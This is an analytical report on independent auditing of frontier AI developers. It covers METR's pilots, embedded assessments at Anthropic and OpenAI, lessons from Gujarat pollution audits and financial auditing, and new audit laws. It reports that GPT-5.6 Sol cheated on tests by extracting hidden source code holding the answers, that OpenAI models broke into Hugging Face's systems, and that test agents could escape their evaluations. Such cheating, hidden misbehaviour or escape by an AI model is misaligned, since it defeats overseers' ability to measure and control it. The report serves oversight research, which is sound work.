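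METR disclosed a serious weakness in the pilot. A company could withdraw for any reason, without the public being told, until it approved the release of its information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't know whether another withdrew and kept a worse case out of the report. Companies could also redact or anonymize details, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

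METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its behavior. It pushed back on redactions only when it thought they were important, sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Any careful writer drops weak claims, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls.

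### GPT-5.6 Sol: publication by permission

A month after the four-company report, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on terms that gave the developer more control. OpenAI provided both the finished model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with the raw reasoning, a setup guide for testers and updated answers to questions from the four-company exercise. METR told readers that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post.

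METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. METR did not treat any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

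METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. It was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents of bad behavior, which suggested that worse tendencies would be noticed and reported too. But if a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved or it might have learned to hide its misbehavior better, and METR wrote that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

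OpenAI asked for no change that METR found objectionable, and METR again had an informal understanding that the review was about confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information. METR warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". That warning is correct whatever OpenAI's intentions were, because readers learn less from a favorable conclusion when the company could have blocked an unfavorable one.

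### Moving inside

An embedded assessor works temporarily inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such assessment of a frontier developer to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October METR reported on three more weeks of tests at OpenAI, again with Redwood. The assessors found previously unknown weaknesses in internal monitoring at both companies.

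Assessors wanted to work inside AI companies because many dangers arise long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which originated much earlier in development. The risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond to alarms.

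Companies have their own security reason to prefer that assessors work in company offices on company laptops, because assessors then hold less data that could be lost or stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that other attackers had probed its servers in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked but called both incidents near misses.

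In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI set out ten days later. Assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company manages an activity's risks adequately, and check whether staff had kept to the conditions in them. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

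Charnock and colleagues propose a more demanding standard. They want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, and to hear the reasons for any refusal. They also want assessment to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and serious unresolved concerns to go to the board. Neither company's arrangement clearly meets the whole standard, but Anthropic's is closer.

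### The two arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team can use internal tools and systems on roughly the same terms as the company's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

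On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with four organizations. Each has its own task.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for another test of the company's monitoring.

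Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. The description fits, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

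Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms, and the table draws on them where the four agreements may differ.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up its own research | A separate, agreed task for each assessor |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's commitment | Apollo Research: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
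| Staff | Six | Apollo Research: six. Transluce: a team that OpenAI must approve |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, data, records and staff. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Payment | Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
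| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but in Apollo Research's case not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Publication and delay | No veto over METR's conclusions | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for a delay. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Disputes | METR can make it known that Anthropic has used its redaction rights | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
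| Right to describe limits | METR can say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain their conditions and how restrictions affected their conclusions |

The rule on internal-only models is a serious restriction because Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and risks inside a company are a main reason for embedding assessors. If the worst result concerns that model, the public will not read about it, though the board committee will, since it receives the complete report. Transluce will also publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

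### The first findings from inside Anthropic

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published its first high-access findings, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In August Anthropic had publicly described the effect as significant but smaller than a doubling. The unredacted risk report, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the report's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

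The public statement, though not false, gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin that the company's own figures did not show. Only someone with both versions could have noticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

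But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders therefore had to rely on METR's judgment on the points where experts might have disagreed.

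Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was expressing personal views, had argued against this kind of outcome a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control. Cotra thinks the field needs more published evidence, so that rival companies can copy what works and outside scientists can judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly.

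The argument is convincing for evidence about safeguards. It is harder to apply to evidence that reveals a method for speeding up AI research, because publishing the method could worsen the danger being studied. A possible compromise is to show such evidence in full to a body that has no use for the method, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's board committee. However, a committee tied to the company is a weak substitute for independent readers.

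### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics argue that OpenAI's pilots give assessors much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

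Apollo Research's team can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI declined to attest. The attestation rule is partly sensible, because it keeps office rumor out of a public report. The approval rule is more troubling because, as Von Arx pointed out, employees tell assessors what the assessors are missing, and an employee with something awkward to say is unlikely to say it in front of their employer.

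OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI says the pilots fulfill its commitments under a White House accord, which may be true, but those commitments are different from what Altman promised.

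The critics are right that the assessors don't have employee-level access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI chose credible assessors and nobody forced it to. How much the shortfall matters depends on what follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. It is too early to judge either pilot by its results, since Transluce's was due to begin in early December and Apollo Research's four-month pilot runs into 2027.

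### What the company gains, and what it keeps

A company that invites outside assessors gets expert criticism at little cost. Anthropic learned that it had made a mistake about its own training, and both companies learned of gaps in their monitoring. An honest company should want this criticism even if it is never made public. Inviting assessors also helps with the adverse selection described earlier, because a careful developer can distinguish itself in a way that a careless one would hesitate to copy. And it may persuade legislators that they don't need to make assessments mandatory, which would benefit the company whether or not they were right.

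The company can still end the assessment. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence and staffing. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei used as a comparison, do not need the bank's permission to stay.

The effect on deterrence depends on how much it would cost to throw the assessors out. Call this cost C, and suppose that ending the arrangement would bury whatever the assessors had found. A company caught skipping a safeguard can then accept the expected consequences, e × L, or pay C, and it will choose the cheaper. Its expected loss is no longer d × e × L but

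d × min(e × L, C)

With the earlier numbers, S is $20 million, e × L is $250 million, and d is 0.10 with a good assessor on site. If removing the assessors would cost the company $300 million in lost trust, its expected loss is 0.10 × $250 million = $25 million, which is more than S, so it keeps the safeguard. If removing them would cost $100 million, the expected loss falls to 0.10 × $100 million = $10 million, and the company skips the safeguard. The expected loss equals S when C is $200 million. If the company can remove the assessors without anyone noticing, C is close to zero and even a skilled assessor deters nothing.

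By this measure, the silent exit was the worst feature of the four-company report. Anthropic's arrangement does better. The company publicized it, so ending it would attract attention. Anthropic also has no veto, so it could not suppress conclusions METR had already reached, though it could still prevent future ones. The drawback of OpenAI's pilots is that they expire. OpenAI could let an agreement lapse without expelling anyone, and a lapse would draw little press coverage.

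A company's power to stop an assessment can also affect what assessors publish without being used. METR showed restraint over redactions and comparisons in the four-company report because it wanted to keep relationships its work depends on, and no company had to threaten it. This lowers e in the inequality, because some findings reach the public in a milder form or without the company's name. Charnock and colleagues propose fixing access rights and terms in advance. As the practice matures, they also propose taking serious concerns to a government body when the company's own governance has failed to deal with them. An easier step would be for every assessor to secure the right to announce when an arrangement began, when it ended and who ended it.

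## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

METR depends on AI companies for access. In most industries, auditors also depend for their income on the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

### How honest auditors reach convenient conclusions

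This conflict of interest can bias findings even if every auditor gives an honest opinion. Suppose a model is a borderline case, and any honest auditor has a 70% chance of approving it. A company that must accept the auditor it is assigned has that same 70% chance of approval. If it can consult three auditors and hire the most favorable, and their judgments are independent, its chance rises to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

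Auditors also want to be hired again. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

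A conflict of interest can also affect an audit's scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may even have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai objects that the accord between the White House and AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining independence or saying who is qualified to do them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

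### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on fixing this conflict comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors probably didn't take them all.

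Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was fixed at about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit, while plants under the old system paid about $480 on average. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

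To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers secretly re-checked some of those plants too and found that 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% were over it when re-checked. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued, and readings still clustered suspiciously below the particle limit.

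Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

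The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. In the earlier inequality, honest audits raised d for every plant, but e × L was large enough to make cleaning up worthwhile only for the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits.

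### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant under that system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. With re-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

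Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else may have changed that year. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise re-check, which is tentative evidence that re-checks improve accuracy even without the other changes.

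The experiment's clearer lesson is that certification and rotation were not enough. The old system had both, and its auditors still misreported on a large scale. This is a warning for AI, where both are popular proposals.

In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. Plants can therefore still pay for their own audits, as long as they cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the price. J-PAL's account gives results only for the original experiment, so it does not show whether the statewide version works as well.

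### How far the result carries over to AI

The basic conflict is the same in AI, but two conditions that made the reform work in Gujarat are missing. One is a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's two regions, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it needed. AI evaluators are few and specialized, so a company that needs a biological weapons assessment can easily guess which evaluator it will get.

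The other is an agreed way to measure. Two technicians who sample the same wastewater a few days apart should get similar numbers. But METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

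This weakens re-checks. Let B be what an auditor gains from a falsely favorable report, r the chance of a re-check, q the chance that a re-check exposes the falsehood, and V what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays when

r × q × V > B

Suppose B is $1 million in future business and r is 20%, as in Gujarat. If a re-check always exposes a false report, V must exceed $5 million. If the second auditor can distinguish a false report from a reasonable difference of opinion only half the time, q is 0.5 and V must exceed $10 million, which may be more than a small auditor is worth. When measurements are disputed, accuracy pay also lets auditors earn the bonus by guessing what the re-checker will conclude instead of reporting what they found.

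AI re-checks could start with questions that have firm answers, such as whether the tested model is the one customers use or whether a log supports the claimed testing hours. For harder questions, Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Basing anyone's pay on that rate would be unwise until it is known.

### Arthur Andersen and the overseer of auditors

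Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling cheap reports, whereas Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a reputation to protect. In 2000 its client Enron, an energy trader, paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to how Enron accounted for its deals, Enron complained, and Andersen took the specialist off Enron matters. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, soon lost its own business.

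In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which limited the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress required only the lead partner to rotate.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects and can punish auditors. It replaced a system in which audit firms reviewed one another. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years.

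Investors seem to trust audited accounts more as a result. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices reacted to a given surprise in a company's earnings, on the theory that investors react more to numbers they believe. After inspections began, the reaction grew by almost 20% relative to companies whose foreign auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. The effect was similar among small auditors, whose first inspections came in different years, so other parts of the Act are unlikely to explain it. Investors' trust in an audit is indirect evidence of its quality, however, and Gipper and Leuz had both held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB.

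*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* provides more direct evidence. When inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's internal control audits, the firm later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients that deserved them because their accounts contained errors. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors did more work.

Inspectors still find many poor audits. The PCAOB judged 31% of the 4,668 audits it inspected at the largest firms between 2009 and 2022 deficient, according to figures published by NACD, an association of company directors. Fewer than 1% led to a major correction of the client's accounts. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), the auditors' trade body, produced that analysis. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* explains that a deficiency usually means the auditor collected too little evidence, and that the accounts may still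 be right. This is fair, but accounts get corrected only if somebody finds the error, so a low correction rate can't prove that the audits were sound.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and authorizes employees of companies such as Boeing to check designs on its behalf, while the company continues to pay them. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

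A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and that the pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

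The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself instead of delegating it. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee authorized to do the work. OpenAI, by contrast, approves the members of Transluce's assessment team.

### Paying and assigning AI auditors

Donations and payments from AI companies currently fund AI assessors. Brundage and colleagues want fees that never depend on an audit's result, but acknowledge that an auditor may still hope for more work. They list several other funding sources without choosing one, and want progress on how to fund audits by the end of 2026.

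| Who pays | Attraction | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | The audited company cannot withhold the money | Donors can lose interest, and may have their own ties to the industry |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about harm they have insured |
| A pool run by a regulator | One body can set fair fees | It needs a law and administrators, and politicians can cut it |
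| Business customers | They want to know whether the product is safe | Each would prefer that another customer paid, and none buys the internal models |
| A levy on developers | All competitors share the bill | An industry body that runs it may protect its members |

The sums are small for this industry. At the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost $10 million in total. A levy run by someone other than the developers looks like the best of these options because it resembles the fixed charge Gujarat adopted. But it would not solve the problem of access. METR takes no money from frontier developers and still softened some of its reports to stay on good terms with them.

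Having a third party assign auditors would prevent companies from shopping for one. The drawback is a worse match, since the assigned auditor may lack the right specialists or need months to understand the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning is expensive. An AI scheme could draw at random from a short list of auditors qualified for the particular risk, but drawing from only two names would make little difference.

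### Rotation, cooling-off periods and limits on income

Changing audit firms periodically brings in people with no earlier conclusions to defend, but it loses what the previous firm learned and exposes the company's secrets to another organization. Changing only the lead auditor within the same firm, as American law requires for financial audits, preserves more of that knowledge, though the audit is less independent than it would be with a new firm.

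Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction. In AI this would exclude many of the people who understand the newest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent former employees could work as subcontractors on a specific technical task, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. The subcontractors themselves might still own shares, because former employees of private companies often can't sell them quickly.

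In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. There are few frontier AI developers, and a specialist auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each. AI auditors would therefore need a higher limit or customers other than frontier developers.

### Accreditation, liability and an overseer

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates for specialties such as biosecurity. This would help customers recognize incompetent auditors. But training and examinations take time, and established firms may push for requirements that keep out newcomers. Accreditation also tests what auditors know, and lack of knowledge was not the main problem in Gujarat.

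The threat of lawsuits gives auditors a reason to be careful. It may also drive them away from the most dangerous systems, because one large claim could bankrupt a small evaluator that earned a modest fee. A company might also sue over an honest finding that lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues favor a limited safe harbor for auditors who follow good practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. It makes sense to protect auditors from companies that dislike their findings but keep auditors liable for negligence. Insurance would cover some of that risk, and auditors would pass the cost on in their fees.

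An overseer modeled on the PCAOB could set standards, repeat some audits with the same access, and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint its board, with many members from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or industry to control the overseer. The overseer would be slow to establish and would compete with auditors for the same experts. Each repeated audit would also expose confidential material a second time. Of these remedies, an overseer has the most evidence behind it, since both the PCAOB and the Gujarat re-checks improved auditors' work. Whether a government should license AI auditors is a separate question that depends on the laws that require audits.

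### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. More than 100 of them were technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute.

Hiring has replaced money as METR's main constraint. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It had only 35 staff that month, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of a Business Insider report. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000, at which $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said a lack of talent was preventing it from growing many times larger. METR has since placed six people at Anthropic, equal to about a sixth of that staff.

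Brundage and colleagues think universities are the most promising source of recruits, because many researchers and graduate students have the technical skills and could use the income. Accounting and security firms could supply people who know how to examine records and interview staff. But expanding the auditing field too fast is risky. In Gujarat, a court created demand for audits before anyone checked their quality, and auditors met it with cheap reports at $200 each.

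### Auditors as a security risk

An evaluator that works with several developers may hold confidential information from all of them and have access to models whose safeguards are switched off. A thief might find it easier to steal from a nonprofit with 35 staff than from any of the companies. In May, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR increased its spending on security afterwards.

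An AI agent under test could also break out of its evaluation and attack someone else's computers. METR made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that this had happened. Working on company premises reduces the risk of theft but makes assessors more dependent on the company for equipment and access. Security standards for auditors are therefore necessary, even though they raise costs and favor large firms.

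### Are only laboratory staff competent?

Some people think outsiders cannot do the job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official's view that the companies have the most expertise. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. These reviewers would be competent, but they would have a stake in the result and would learn their rivals' secrets.

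Outside evaluators already have close ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. According to Curi, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

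A team with no laboratory experience would miss a great deal, but much of an audit consists of comparing records and asking awkward questions. METR exposed Anthropic's mistake about its own training by asking for details. Boeing's authorized employees were experts on its aircraft, yet the FAA did not hear about the simulator test. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. An AI audit can use former laboratory staff for the technical work if somebody without their ties leads it, signs the report and answers to an overseer.

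## Audits that governments require or have negotiated

METR works inside AI companies only because they let it in, but some governments have begun to require audits or negotiate them with companies. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual audits of frontier developers, a member of Congress introduced a bill that would do the same nationally, and six companies agreed with the White House to hire auditors by the end of the year. New York City and the European Union already required audits of other kinds of software, and their experience is the best available guide to how such requirements work in practice.

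### Following a plan and having a good one

Most of the new American rules start from a frontier AI framework, a document in which the company describes how it will assess and reduce the worst dangers. An auditor can check whether the company did what its framework said (a compliance audit) or judge whether the company's plans and safeguards reduce the danger enough (an adequacy assessment).

Compliance audits check whether a company followed its own plan, so they favor companies that promise less. If a company promises that outside biologists will test each new model for four weeks and they stop after three, its auditor must report a deviation. A company that promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate can decide against it after a brief discussion and still pass.

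The incentive to remove promises grows with the number of promises. If a framework contains n specific promises, staff break each one with probability u in a given year, and the auditor catches each breach with probability d, then the expected number of bad findings a year is n × u × d. With 40 promises, a 5% chance of breaking each and a 50% chance of detection, the expected number is one. The company could reduce it by training its staff better, but it could also delete 30 of the promises, which would cut it to 0.25 at no cost.

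Adequacy assessments avoid this problem, but they require a standard for what counts as adequate, and there is no agreed standard for frontier AI. The table shows which approach each scheme takes.

| Scheme | Who is covered | What the auditor checks | Who may audit | Who sees the report | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the act and the company's own framework | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the company | Public and state officials, redacted | State can sue; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
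| FRONTIER Act (a bill), compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending across three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | As in Illinois | Public, redacted; Commerce Department, probably in full | Fines up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending across three years | Whether safeguards are good enough | Organizations with a federal license | Public, redacted; Commerce Department, in full | Company must respond; the government can halt a model if catastrophe is imminent |
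| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No agreed standard | An "external auditor", with no definition of independence | No deadline for any report | No penalty |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring software | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | An independent auditor, without a license | Public, in summary | Nothing automatic |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Legal duties, including whether steps against risks are effective | Independent organizations with proven expertise | European Commission; public, redacted | Company must fix the problem or explain itself |
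| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed | The model's most serious risks | Qualified independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office | Company must take the findings into account |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk SLG, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start a year later. An auditor hired in January 2028 will have little conduct to examine under the act, so the first informative reports may not appear until 2029.

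The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the dangers of using models internally, but the act sets no minimum standard for that approach.

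The auditor also checks the company's other disclosures, such as the report it must publish with each new model. Two other rules limit evasion. A company may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and if it materially changes its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. The second rule does not prevent a company from writing a weak framework at the start.

Illinois does not license auditors, but it requires them to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract with the company would disqualify an auditor.

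Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, without redactions. The company may make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Illinois General Assembly also gave state officials a right only to a redacted version, so those who enforce the act may not see the evidence behind a finding.

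A bad report has no automatic consequence. The state's attorney general can sue a company for failing to follow its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the running example, a company saves $20 million by skipping a safeguard. Even if it were caught and fined the maximum every time, it would have to commit eight violations before the fines exceeded its savings. The act will therefore deter companies mainly through how customers, investors and employees respond to the report.

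### New York does not require an audit

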